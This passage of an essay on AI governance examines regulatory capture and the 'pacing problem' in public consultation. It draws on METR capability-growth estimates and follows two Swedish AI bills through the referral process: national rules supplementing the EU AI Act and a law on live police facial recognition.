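It is hard to say how much of this amounts to capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They state that the study doesn't measure the extent of capture, and its sample and coding show why. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with the subject, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Two people coded each article separately, and in 35 articles they had identified no mechanism in common before they discussed them. The list also includes simple lawbreaking, which most people wouldn't call influence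 over regulation, but it is useful as a guide to what to look for.

Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though they disliked how much influence companies had. The interviews took place in January and February, when little AI law existed for companies to capture.

Referral may at least widen the range of people consulted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The Swedish referral list for the AI report included Amazon, but also the Ombudsman for Children.

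### Consultation for show

A consultation is symbolic if the government holds it mainly to show that it asked. The minister may want the law to look legitimate, or may be legally required to consult. In both cases the government has already decided, and officials read the comments to find support for the decision or to prepare answers to critics.

American agencies also have a legal reason to answer comments they don't intend to follow, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a comment. Their lawyers therefore make sure that the final document responds to the strongest objections. The most careful reply goes to whoever is most likely to sue, often a large company. Love, whose research Tran and colleagues summarise, argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency that discusses a company's comment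 over three pages may be rejecting it, so anyone who counts how often agencies mention companies will overestimate the companies' influence.

Agencies also have a reason not to change a proposed rule much, since a final rule that differs too much from it needs a new round of comments. They therefore run less risk if they settle the main questions with interested parties beforehand and publish a proposal that needs only small corrections. American administrative lawyers have long complained that agencies do this, and that the public round mostly produces a record for judges to review.

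In Sweden a ministry has much less reason to fear judges. Its replies may still be defensive, but they are written for the Council on Legislation, the opposition and the press. The inquiry system also helps, because the proposal usually isn't the minister's own. But the government writes the inquiry's terms of reference. If it tells an investigator to propose how the police may use a certain AI tool, the referral bodies will receive a report on how to use it, and objections to the police using it at all will come too late.

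Ministers can reject a proposed change in good faith. A Swedish ministry can't rewrite the EU AI Act, even if many referral bodies dislike it, and it can't satisfy two respondents who want opposite things. Critics who call a referral round symbolic need to show that ministers could have changed the text and that no argument would have persuaded them to.

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Bagley, an American law professor, argues that strict procedures protect agencies from capture and make their decisions legitimate less directly than lawyers tend to assume. More rounds of comment, or a duty to write longer replies, could leave ministers as stubborn as before and give well-staffed companies another document to file.

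### What would prove capture

Stigler thought that researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, considers this much too easy. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some, including some who did nothing to bring the rule about.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

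- say what the public interest was in the particular case, in terms specific enough for others to dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the industry
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would take the railways' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture but, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one lawyer expected capture. They think the regulation of American airlines before 1978 comes closest to passing the test, but even there they are not convinced that the airlines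 caused the bad policy.

Capture is plausible but similarly unproven in an example from AI. Two of the experts in the 2024 interviews brought up Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His lobbying is enough to establish intent and action. But people disagree on whether lighter rules for a European challenger would have harmed the public, and the French government could well have wanted to protect a national champion without any prompting.

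Carpenter and Moss concede that such a demanding test may miss some real cases, but they believe that false accusations are far more common. The test's requirement of intent is a harder problem for referral. If Wagner is right that companies can dominate a rule merely by being thorough, the public may lose out without any capture in Carpenter's sense. It seems better to count this as a separate fault of the procedure than to stretch the definition of capture.

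The public interest is also hard to define for a law that doesn't exist yet. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that, for agency rules, one could define it by the statute the agency is carrying out, since elected representatives passed that statute. A new AI bill has no such statute behind it. But when a country writes national additions to the EU AI Act, one can judge a company's comment by whether it moved the national text towards the act's aims or away from them.

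Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or started over. Stigler's followers often treated evidence of influence as a case for deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Likewise, if companies use referral to weaken a few clauses of an otherwise useful AI law, that is a reason to fix the procedure, and perhaps the clauses, but hardly a reason to stop consulting.

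### Telling the two objections apart

The obvious test is to compare the text before and after the comments, and to record who asked for each change.

| What the comparison finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The text often changes, mostly as firms asked | Firms may be winning through their comments |
| The text rarely changes for anyone, however good the argument | The consultation is for show |
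| The text rarely changes, but it suited firms before it went out | Firms had their influence earlier |
| The text changes for many kinds of respondents, depending on their arguments | Neither objection holds |

A fair comparison of success rates has to match requests of the same kind and importance, because a ministry can treat everyone alike and still grant more of one group's requests. Suppose that firms and voluntary associations each make 100 requests, and the ministry accepts half of all technical corrections and a tenth of all requests to change the law's purpose, whoever makes them. If 75 of the firms' requests and 25 of the associations' are technical corrections, and the rest concern the law's purpose, the ministry grants 40 of the firms' requests and 20 of the associations'. The firms do better because more of their requests are technical corrections. They may have found so many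 technical errors because they could afford specialists, which is Olson's point again.

A lack of changes can also mislead. A ministry that expects trouble from a powerful group may give it what it wants in the first draft, leaving it nothing to ask for. The group's comments will then seem to have no effect, even though it has a great deal of influence. This is most likely where respondents can punish the government, as they can in Switzerland by forcing a referendum. For the same reason, both objections may be partly true of one consultation. The government may bargain with the groups it fears and consult the rest only for show, a difference that an average over all respondents would hide.

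Influence before the referral is harder to trace. A European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the stage before anyone drafts a proposal might be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. In Sweden, a researcher can compare the terms of reference with the inquiry's text, the draft sent to the Council on Legislation and the final bill. If a clause that only one company wanted first appears after the referral, the company's response is the most likely explanation. But if the clause was already in the inquiry's report, the researcher needs to know whom the investigator met, and the referral responses won't include that.

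## The objection that referral is too slow for AI

Most remedies for capture take time. A ministry that wants more respondents, fuller answers and a reasoned reply to each of them needs a longer consultation round, and some critics think AI law is already late. They may not object to the advice itself, but they worry that the technology will have changed by the time a ministry has collected it.

### The pacing problem

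Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who did much to spread the term, argued in 2011 that the gap was widening because technologies were developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower. *Reglering av AI* ("Regulating AI") (Larsson, 2023), a report for the Swedish agency that evaluates growth policy, applied the idea to the EU AI Act.

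Larsson sees a conflict between two things people want from law. They want it to stay the same, so that companies can invest and citizens can foresee what authorities will do. They also want it to fit the technology they use. When it no longer fits, companies don't know what they may build and supervisors don't know what to enforce.

His main example is the drafting of the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined AI by a list of techniques and had no separate rules for systems that generate text or images. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million users. A three-month referral begun on the release date would still have had a month to run. The member states' version of the Act, from December 2022, added rules on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's version, from June 2023, rewrote the definition of AI and added duties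 for the large models underneath such systems. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, complained in May 2023 that legislation was moving too slowly and wanted a code of conduct in place "within weeks". Larsson thinks the Act fell behind schedule partly because AI was developing so fast that legislators had to keep reopening the text.

### The ossification thesis

Marchant's point about slowing institutions has an older counterpart in American administrative law. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, observed that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had removed much of rulemaking's advantage over deciding case by case. According to the ossification thesis, each procedural duty makes an agency slower to issue rules and less willing to revise existing ones.

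McGarity (2013), in *Justice Denied*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, explained how this happens. The courts added to the original procedure by demanding a reply to every significant comment. Congress also required analyses of the effects on small businesses and, for the most expensive rules, a cost-benefit analysis, and presidents ordered further analyses. Most of these duties sound reasonable individually, but together they give a company's consultants a great deal to attack, and the agency can't safely leave any attack unanswered.

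McGarity's example is OSHA, the workplace safety agency, which in its early years set standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and cotton dust, among others. It issued fewer standards as the duties accumulated. By his account, OSHA had issued no significant health standard since 2001 and had only just proposed a rule on silica dust, which it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year.

For AI, the bigger problem comes after the first rule is made. An agency that has gone through a long process to make a rule has a strong incentive to leave it alone, even when it is out of date. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its main air quality standards every five years, but it has rarely finished a review unless somebody sued. Agencies also stop experimenting, because a temporary rule is only worth trying if they can drop it easily.

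McGarity's thesis applies only partly to referral. Several studies have found American rulemaking less ossified than he claimed, and in reply he limits his claim to rules with very high stakes. He also counts public comment among the great virtues of the original procedure, so his work gives little support for abolishing it. He attributes ossification largely to agencies' fear of judges, which Swedish ministries have little of. But his point about the difficulty of revising rules does apply to referral. If every amendment to an AI law needs its own investigation and its own three-month round, a government will delay amendments and combine them.

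### How far AI moves during a referral

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how quickly their capabilities are improving. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

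The time horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. It grows by a factor of 2^0.83, or about 1.8, during a three-month referral. If it takes 22 months to get from an inquiry's mandate to the finished law, much less than the Cybersecurity Act took, the factor is 2^6.1, or about 70. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At this pace they would reach 48 hours by the end of the referral and nearly 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, by the time the law was ready.

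The growth depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) described a slower trend, with a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

| Time that passes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the referral alone) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 19 months (the whole path without the referral) | 39 times | 6.6 times |
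| 22 months (the whole path) | 69 times | 8.8 times |

A government that dropped the referral and changed nothing else would still pass its law after a 39-fold rise. The objection therefore applies to the whole legislative process, of which the comment period is only a small part. The referral's share would be larger if it included the time officials spend on the answers afterwards, though they would need some of that time to write the bill anyway.

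The factor of 70 is also sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change the factor to 47 or 111. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. If that error is the same for every model, it affects the 27 hours but not the growth.

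The factor also does not mean that AI became 70 times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress also varies by kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest tests included designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

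*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. So a ministry writing rules for offices and hospitals may have more time than the software tests imply, though it would still be unwise to assume that nothing important will change in 22 months.

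### Which rules go out of date

Swedish courts still apply the Contracts Act of 1915. As Larsson points out, it covers a bus ticket bought with a smartphone. The act deals with promises and what counts as reasonable conduct, which have changed much less than the means of making a contract. Rules on AI also vary in how closely they depend on current technology.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What makes it date | How much a slow procedure hurts |
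|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and rights | Which authority supervises hiring software; a right to appeal against an automated refusal | A change in who builds or uses AI | Little |
| Duties | Keeping logs, reporting serious incidents, having a person oversee the system | A change in how people use AI | It depends on the wording |
| Thresholds, lists and test methods | A limit on training compute; a list of banned practices; a named safety test | Almost any new generation of models | A great deal |

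A country can decide whether the data protection authority or the consumer agency should inspect a hiring system without knowing whether the system can work alone for an hour or a week. An EU country makes this kind of rule when it names the supervising authorities for the AI Act, and the 3.6-month doubling is a weak reason to hurry it. A rushed choice could leave two authorities disputing the same case for years. Changes in AI can still affect these rules, since a law that makes "the provider" responsible gets harder to apply if several companies adapt the same model one after another.

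It is harder to predict how long a duty will stay workable, because that depends so much on its wording. A law might require a person to approve every step that an AI agent takes. That is tolerable if the agent takes a dozen steps, but on a job that would take a person 27 hours, the approver might do little except click. A duty to be able to stop the agent and account for what it did would stay workable for longer. Referral can help because a hospital or a bank could tell the ministry which of these duties it can still carry out when the next model arrives.

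The objection is strongest against numerical thresholds and lists. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Lists go out of date mostly because they omit harmful practices that nobody had thought of when they were written. Existing entries, such as a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour, remain sound.

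Test methods may go out of date fastest. METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025, revised it by January 2026 and had added much longer tasks by November. If a law had named the original set as its official test, supervisors would now learn little from that test about the best models.

A test that stays useful until the time horizon has grown eightfold would last three doublings, or just under eleven months at the present rate. A three-month referral would use up more than a quarter of that time, and the full 22-month legislative path is more than twice as long as the test's useful life. Without the referral, the path would still take 19 months, which is too long. A rule that relies on such a test therefore doesn't belong in an act of parliament, with or without referral.

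### What the critics would do instead

Most critics still want parliament to decide the purposes, rights and institutions of AI regulation, but to leave the details that soon go out of date to methods that don't require a new act for each change. These methods may not be quick in practice.

In the EU, the legislature can let the Commission amend the less essential parts of a law through delegated acts. The Commission consults national experts, and the amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, usually within two months. The 2021 proposal would have let the Commission update the list of AI techniques in this way. Sweden can similarly leave details to government ordinances and agency regulations.

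Governments can also rely on codes of practice. Under the AI Act, a voluntary code explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Voluntary arrangements can also be made without any underlying law. In July 2023 the White House got seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to promise internal and external safety testing before they released new products. Larsson considers speed the strength of such soft rules, but sees an obvious weakness in their lack of sanctions.

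Specialist bodies, in Europe mainly CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards. Once the EU has recognised a standard for the AI Act, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The statute can then require adequate accuracy, for example, while engineers work out how to measure it.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a system under an authority's supervision. Some sandboxes suspend certain rules for a limited time, while others only offer close advice on how to comply. Sweden's data protection authority chose the advisory kind for a pilot on a health project. A legislature can also add a sunset clause, which gives a rule an expiry date so that somebody has to review it.

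In a real emergency, a government can act first and consult later. American agencies do this by issuing "interim final" rules, which take effect at once, and usually inviting comments afterwards. McGarity finds the growing use of these rules especially worrying, because an agency can leave an interim rule in force indefinitely without ever issuing a final one.

### The cost of having to start again

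The usual reply is that the government may soon have to rewrite a rule it made quickly. Larsson thinks that if the EU had kept to its first timetable and finished the AI Act at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT was taking off, there would have been an obvious risk of the Act working badly for general systems like ChatGPT.

Although this is a good argument against haste, it is weak support for delay. Nobody held up the Act to wait for ChatGPT, and a longer procedure could just as easily end shortly before the next unexpected development. Referral deserves credit only if the respondents find something the drafters missed.

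Sweden's referral of the same law is a small example of that. The government sent out the Commission's proposal on 21 May 2021 and wanted answers by 24 June. Larsson suspects that the referral bodies struggled to master such a complex text in five weeks. Yet several of them, including the universities of Lund and Linköping, objected that the definition of AI was far too broad, and the European Parliament later rewrote it. This doesn't show that the Swedish answers caused the change, but it suggests that even a short round can find a weak point.

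People can't rely on flexible rules. If the Commission can add techniques to the legal definition of AI, a product that the law didn't cover in January may be covered by autumn. Larsson doubts that the definition of AI can count as a less essential part of a law on AI. A company that has rebuilt its record-keeping for one version of a rule also has to pay to change it for the next.

The faster methods may also give fewer people a say. McGarity warned in 1992 that agencies were turning to less participatory ways of regulating to avoid the burdens of rulemaking. Critics of European standard-setting ask how consumer groups with little money can follow long technical discussions, and whether engineers should decide what respect for fundamental rights requires. Information capture is at least as much a concern in standards committees as in referrals.

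The harder a rule is for the government to correct, the more consultation it needs in advance. If an authority can replace a faulty test within a month, it may do better to publish the test early and let users find the faults. Parliament can't replace a badly chosen supervisor that easily, and by then the supervisor will have hired staff and opened cases, so three months of comments beforehand seem worthwhile.

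## Two Swedish AI bills followed through referral

Sweden has recently sent two AI bills out for comment. The first supplements the EU AI Act and mostly sets out which authority supervises what. The second lets the police search for a particular face in live camera footage. The first referral shows whom a ministry consults about a general AI law and what those consulted object to. The police bill is better for tracing the effect of comments, because readers can compare its wording before the referral, after it and in the final act.

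### The law supplementing the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to name supervisory authorities, set penalties and provide a regulatory sandbox. Sweden appointed an inquiry to propose how to do this. It took just under ten months and handed its report to the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, on 6 October 2025. Slottner's slides from that day, *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (2025), list eleven proposed supervisors. The telecoms regulator, PTS, would have the main responsibility and coordinate the others. The data protection authority would supervise biometrics, policing and migration. The financial supervisor would supervise insurance and share credit scoring with the data protection authority. A toy containing AI could fall under three authorities, one each for electrical safety, chemicals and consumer protection.

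The inquiry's 23 advisers came from three ministries, 17 agencies and the association of municipalities and regions. None came from a company, so a firm that wanted to influence the proposal at this stage would have had to approach the investigator another way. Only four of the eleven proposed supervisors were represented. For the other seven, including the medical products agency, the referral was presumably the first formal opportunity to say whether they could do the work.

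The Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) sent the report out on 11 November 2025 and asked for answers by 23 February 2026, just under fifteen weeks later. Its list has 146 names, which fall roughly into the following groups.

| Type of body | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies and other national authorities | 60 | PTS, the police, the Equality Ombudsman, seven county boards |
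| Municipalities, regions and one university hospital | 36 | Stockholm, Kiruna, Region Skåne |
| Firms | 16 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Ericsson, Klarna, Spotify |
| Universities and research organisations | 9 | Karolinska Institutet, Uppsala University, AI Sweden |
| Other associations and foundations | 8 | The Bar Association, the consumers' association, the children's helpline Bris |
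| Courts | 6 | Three administrative courts, two administrative courts of appeal, one district court |
| Business associations | 6 | TechSverige, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise |
| Trade unions | 5 | LO, TCO, the journalists' union |

Public bodies make up 102 of the 146 on the list, or 70%, and firms and business associations together make up 15%. A few of the classifications are debatable (the research institute RISE is also a state-owned company), but the overall proportions are clear. All eleven proposed supervisors are on the list.

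The referral list includes four large American technology companies and two Swedish AI start-ups, Lovable and Sana Labs. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to them. The EU's AI Office supervises those models, while this bill mostly concerns the systems that Swedish authorities will inspect, so their absence matters less.

The lack of groups representing people affected by AI is more serious. The list includes two bodies that represent children and one that represents consumers, but no organisation of patients, disabled people, migrants or benefit claimants. It also omits Dataskydd.net, the privacy group that the Ministry of Defence consulted on cybersecurity; KTH and Chalmers, the country's two best-known technical universities; and Lund University, which had criticised the EU's definition of AI in 2021. It includes no insurers,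 although the AI Act treats AI used to price life and health insurance as high-risk. All of these organisations could still submit comments without an invitation.

### What the respondents found

The most detailed criticism came from the Bar Association (Advokatsamfundet 2026), which had no objection to most of the proposals but pointed out that the inquiry had overlooked legal privilege, the rule that protects what clients tell their lawyers. The supervisors would be able to demand data, inspect premises unannounced and call in the police. If a law firm uses an AI system, the system's logs and training data may contain client information in unexpected places. The inquiry had considered business secrets but had no rule for privileged information.

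The association supplied a clause that would bar supervisors from reading privileged material. It also asked for disputed data to be sealed until a court had ruled on it. If a supervisor requested the data from the firm's software supplier instead, the supplier would have to warn the lawyers before handing anything over, since they might otherwise never find out.

The rule protects clients and exists elsewhere in Swedish law, though lawyers also have an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out of law firms. Leaving it out seems to have been an oversight. The officials and agency experts on the inquiry had little reason to think of the rule, whereas the Bar Association deals with privilege constantly.

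The association also said that if a company's diagnostic software is built into a hospital's critical IT systems, the medical products agency could penalise the company for the product and PTS could penalise it for the infrastructure. It accepted that Sweden needed several supervisors, but doubted that coordination by PTS would be enough. It wanted one authority's finding on a technical question to bind the others in the same case. It also disliked a plan for the data protection authority to certify some systems and then supervise them, because this might make companies less open with the authority.

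The association also pointed out that the penalties clause could become outdated. The clause refers to the AI Act as originally worded, so that companies can see what they may be penalised for. If the EU later adds a duty, Sweden will be unable to penalise breaches of it until parliament amends the clause, even if other member states can. The association asked for a routine to catch such gaps, but did not ask for a different kind of reference.

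Other bodies also criticised points close to their own work. The Institute for Human Rights thought the inquiry had read Article 77 of the AI Act too narrowly. That article gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on high-risk systems. The data protection authority objected to sharing supervision of banned practices with PTS and the financial supervisor. The National Board of Trade, the agency for foreign trade and the EU's internal market, considered the coordination too weak.

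In several of these comments, an authority is also asking to supervise something alone, so it is not a neutral judge of who should do it. But the Bar Association and the Board of Trade, which would have no supervisory role under the proposal, also worried about coordination. The ministry has good reason to take this weakness seriously because bodies with such different interests agree on it.

The round shows that a referral on an AI law can produce specific, usable criticism, at least from bodies that, unlike Sweco, can spare the resources to respond. The inquiry wanted the law to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament has since voted to postpone some of the AI Act's duties (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

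### Live facial recognition

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. To find one person, the software has to compare every face that passes a camera with that person's picture. Member states may allow exceptions to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected or convicted of serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act.

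In a 2024 memorandum, the Swedish government had already suggested using these exceptions, but it left several points unresolved. Kazimir Åberg, a legal expert at the Ministry of Justice, then prepared a full proposal in six months, according to Inside Telecom's *Svensk politi bør få bruke automatisk ansiktsgjenkjenning, foreslår ekspert*. His proposal became Regeringskansliet's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), a ministry memorandum with a complete draft law. The ministry sent it out on 20 March 2025. Its stated aim was to let the police use real-time facial recognition as fully as the AI Act permits.

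No committee of inquiry came first, and in its response Advokatsamfundet objected to preparing such a far-reaching law this way. Reuters' *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition* (2025) shows that the government presented the plan to the press as its own on the day the referral began. Ministers had therefore publicly backed the main idea before the first comment arrived, unlike with an inquiry's report.

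The referral bodies answered by June. The government sent a revised draft to the Council on Legislation on 27 November 2025, and later presented bill 2025/26:150 to parliament. The justice committee reported on 21 May 2026, and parliament approved the bill the following week, as the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* confirms. The government issued the act on 28 May, and it took effect on 1 July, six months later than the memorandum had proposed.

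Most referral bodies supported the law or did not oppose it. The revised draft, Regeringen's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), names the police, the customs service, the Prosecution Authority, several courts and the Ombudsman for Children among them. Civil Rights Defenders, a human rights organisation, opposed it outright. The Bar Association and the Institute for Human Rights advised against the central clause, which lists the purposes of a search, because its wording departed from that of the AI Act.

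### Which objections changed the text

Parliament adopted the government's bill unchanged, so the act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), has the same wording as the bill. The main differences between the versions follow.

| | Memorandum, March 2025 | Draft to the Council, November 2025 | Bill and act, 2026 |
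|---|---|---|---|
| **How necessary a search must be** | "Of exceptional importance" | "Absolutely necessary" | As in the draft |
| **Whom the police may look for** | "A person" | "A specific person" | As in the draft |
| **Searches to prevent a crime** | A tangible risk of a crime against life or safety | An imminent danger of a *serious* crime against life or safety | An imminent risk of a serious crime that endangers another person's life or *physical* safety |
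| **Suspicion needed to look for a suspect** | The person "may be suspected" | The person may be suspected "on reasonable grounds" | As in the draft |
| **Victims of human exploitation** | All forms of exploitation | Only exploitation for sexual services | As in the draft |
| **Attempt, preparation and conspiracy** | Not mentioned | Included if they can lead to four years in prison | As in the draft |
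| **Who permits a search for a convicted person** | A court | A prosecutor | As in the draft |
| **Limits on time and area** | No more than necessary | No more than "absolutely necessary" | As in the draft |
| **Who cancels a permit that is no longer justified** | Whoever applied for it | A prosecutor, whom the police must keep informed | As in the draft |
| **Urgent searches without a permit** | The police must apply within 24 hours | They must also document the search and their reasons | A prosecutor or court also reviews searches that end before a decision on the permit |
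| **Whom the authorities must notify afterwards** | Anyone named in a decision on an investigation, a prosecution or the enforcement of a sentence | Anyone the system found in an investigation or prosecution | As in the draft |

Most of the changes came after the referral, between the memorandum and the November draft, and most made the law stricter. One might have expected fewer, given the prime minister's complaints about such critics.

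The change from "exceptional importance" to "absolutely necessary" is the easiest to trace. The Swedish version of the AI Act uses "absolutely necessary", but so does Swedish data protection law, and the memorandum's drafter avoided the phrase so that the authority granting a permit would not repeat a data protection test. At least seven referral bodies objected, among them Eskilstuna District Court, Lund University and the journalists' union. Some thought "exceptional importance" was a lower standard. Others worried that Swedish courts would come to interpret the requirement differently from the EU's Court of Justice. The government maintained that the two phrases meant practically the same thing, but adopted the EU's phrase to avoid confusion.

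The government accepted criticism of the phrase "a person" more fully. Lund University observed that the clause on victims could cover an open-ended group of possible victims, whereas the AI Act allows only targeted searches. The Svea Court of Appeal made a similar point.

At least eight bodies questioned the phrase "tangible risk", including two district courts, a court of appeal and the judges' association. The AI Act requires a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat. Several respondents also noticed that the clause seemed to cover minor offences. The draft required the danger to be imminent and the crime to be serious.

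The respondents disagreed about whether the proposed degree of suspicion, "may be suspected", met the requirements of the AI Act. The data protection authority and two other bodies thought it fell short. The Svea Court of Appeal thought it complied, but saw a case for the stricter standard because Swedish law uses it for secret surveillance. The government could therefore raise the standard without deciding who was right about EU law.

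The police had also suggested that the law should state that attempts and other incomplete crimes count, and the November draft did so. Two further changes weakened the safeguards. A prosecutor, instead of a court, now decides on searches for convicted people, and the authorities no longer have to notify those people afterwards. In *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), the Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) had opposed dividing permit decisions between prosecutors and courts. The government kept the division but moved searches for convicted people to the prosecutors.

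The referral is the most likely cause of the main changes, since respondents had asked for them and the government named those respondents when discussing their arguments. But an official might have noticed some of the mismatches with the AI Act anyway, and the Council on Legislation might have caught others. There is no way to know how many would have remained without the referral.

Almost all of the successful critics could also point to a place where the Swedish text was looser than the AI Act. If Sweden had allowed more than the Act's exceptions permit, the police would have been breaking EU law, so the government had a strong reason to listen. In a country that writes its own AI law from scratch, referral bodies have no such text to compare the draft with, and ministers would find the same objections easier to refuse.

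The police law is also a weak test of whether firms get what they ask for, because nearly all the bodies whose arguments the government discussed on these points were courts, agencies, universities and rights groups.

### Which objections did not

The government answered many other objections without changing anything, usually in a few sentences:

- The customs service wanted the law to cover every authority that fights crime. The government replied that it could not consider this as part of the same bill.
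- The data protection authority considered "facial recognition" a misleading name, since the law also covers recognition by voice or gait. The government preferred a short title and an explanation in the first section.
- The Chancellor of Justice, the government's chief legal officer, suggested a narrower definition of a public place. The government answered that the police needed the wider one and the AI Act allowed it.
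- The journalists' union asked for an explicit ban on systems that register political opinions, ethnicity or attendance at demonstrations. The government considered this unnecessary because the law gives no room for such registration.
- The Centre for Justice, a public-interest law group, wanted the law to state that it gives the police no new power to collect information. The government agreed that this was so, but saw no need to write it down.
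- The Prosecution Authority, the Chancellor of Justice and others wanted the law to list the Swedish crimes it covers instead of referring to the AI Act's annex. The reference stayed.

Some of these refusals seem reasonable. The reply to the journalists is less reassuring, because the government would have given up little by adding an explicit ban if the law already has that effect, and the ban would have helped anyone who later had to argue the point in court.

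The journalists and the newspaper publishers also thought the AI Act's definition of an AI system was too broad for a police law. The government's answer bears on the pacing problem. It refused to tie the law to a particular technology because the technology is developing fast. It also made the law's references to the AI Act follow any future amendments, unlike the fixed reference in the proposed penalties clause that worried the Bar Association.

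The government had more trouble showing that the police should have the tool at all. Stockholm District Court could not see what concrete benefits it would bring to police work. The government replied that software can do in seconds what would take staff days or weeks, which could be decisive when a suspect is on the run. That is plausible, but the government did not estimate how many more people the police would find.

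Civil Rights Defenders and the Institute for Human Rights argued that the evidence that camera surveillance reduces crime or makes people feel safer is weak. The government replied that the law would not add cameras but only let the police process material they already had, which made it closer to an ordinary investigative method than to secret surveillance. This reply addresses the number of cameras, but not the added intrusion of recognising the people they film. Sweden's camera surveillance law itself treats facial recognition as increasing the risk to privacy, and the government conceded that the searches would restrict the rights of a potentially large number of people.

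This pattern fits the ministers' position, since they had already decided that searches should happen but were willing to rewrite the conditions for them. Critics of the principle had also had an earlier chance to object. JO's *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the Parliamentary Ombudsman's response, notes that the ombudsman had asked the government in September 2024 to weigh the loss of privacy carefully. The 2025 referral might well have seemed to be for show to someone who opposed live recognition altogether, while a judge who had asked for stricter wording would have found it effective.

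In *Promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), the Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern) complained that the government was expanding surveillance through several bills in parallel, which caused great difficulties. Civil Rights Defenders likewise wanted an analysis of the combined effect on privacy. Each bill may be acceptable by itself even if their combined effect is not. This objection does not fit into the referral of a single bill, because the ministry asks for comments on one bill at a time and can answer that the others are outside that bill's scope.

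The next bill, Regeringskansliet's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025), proposed rules for identifying people in recorded material, to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covered the customs service as well as the police. Customs had argued unsuccessfully in the earlier referral for the power to search live footage, and the new proposal seems to give it part of what it wanted.

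### The judges and parliament

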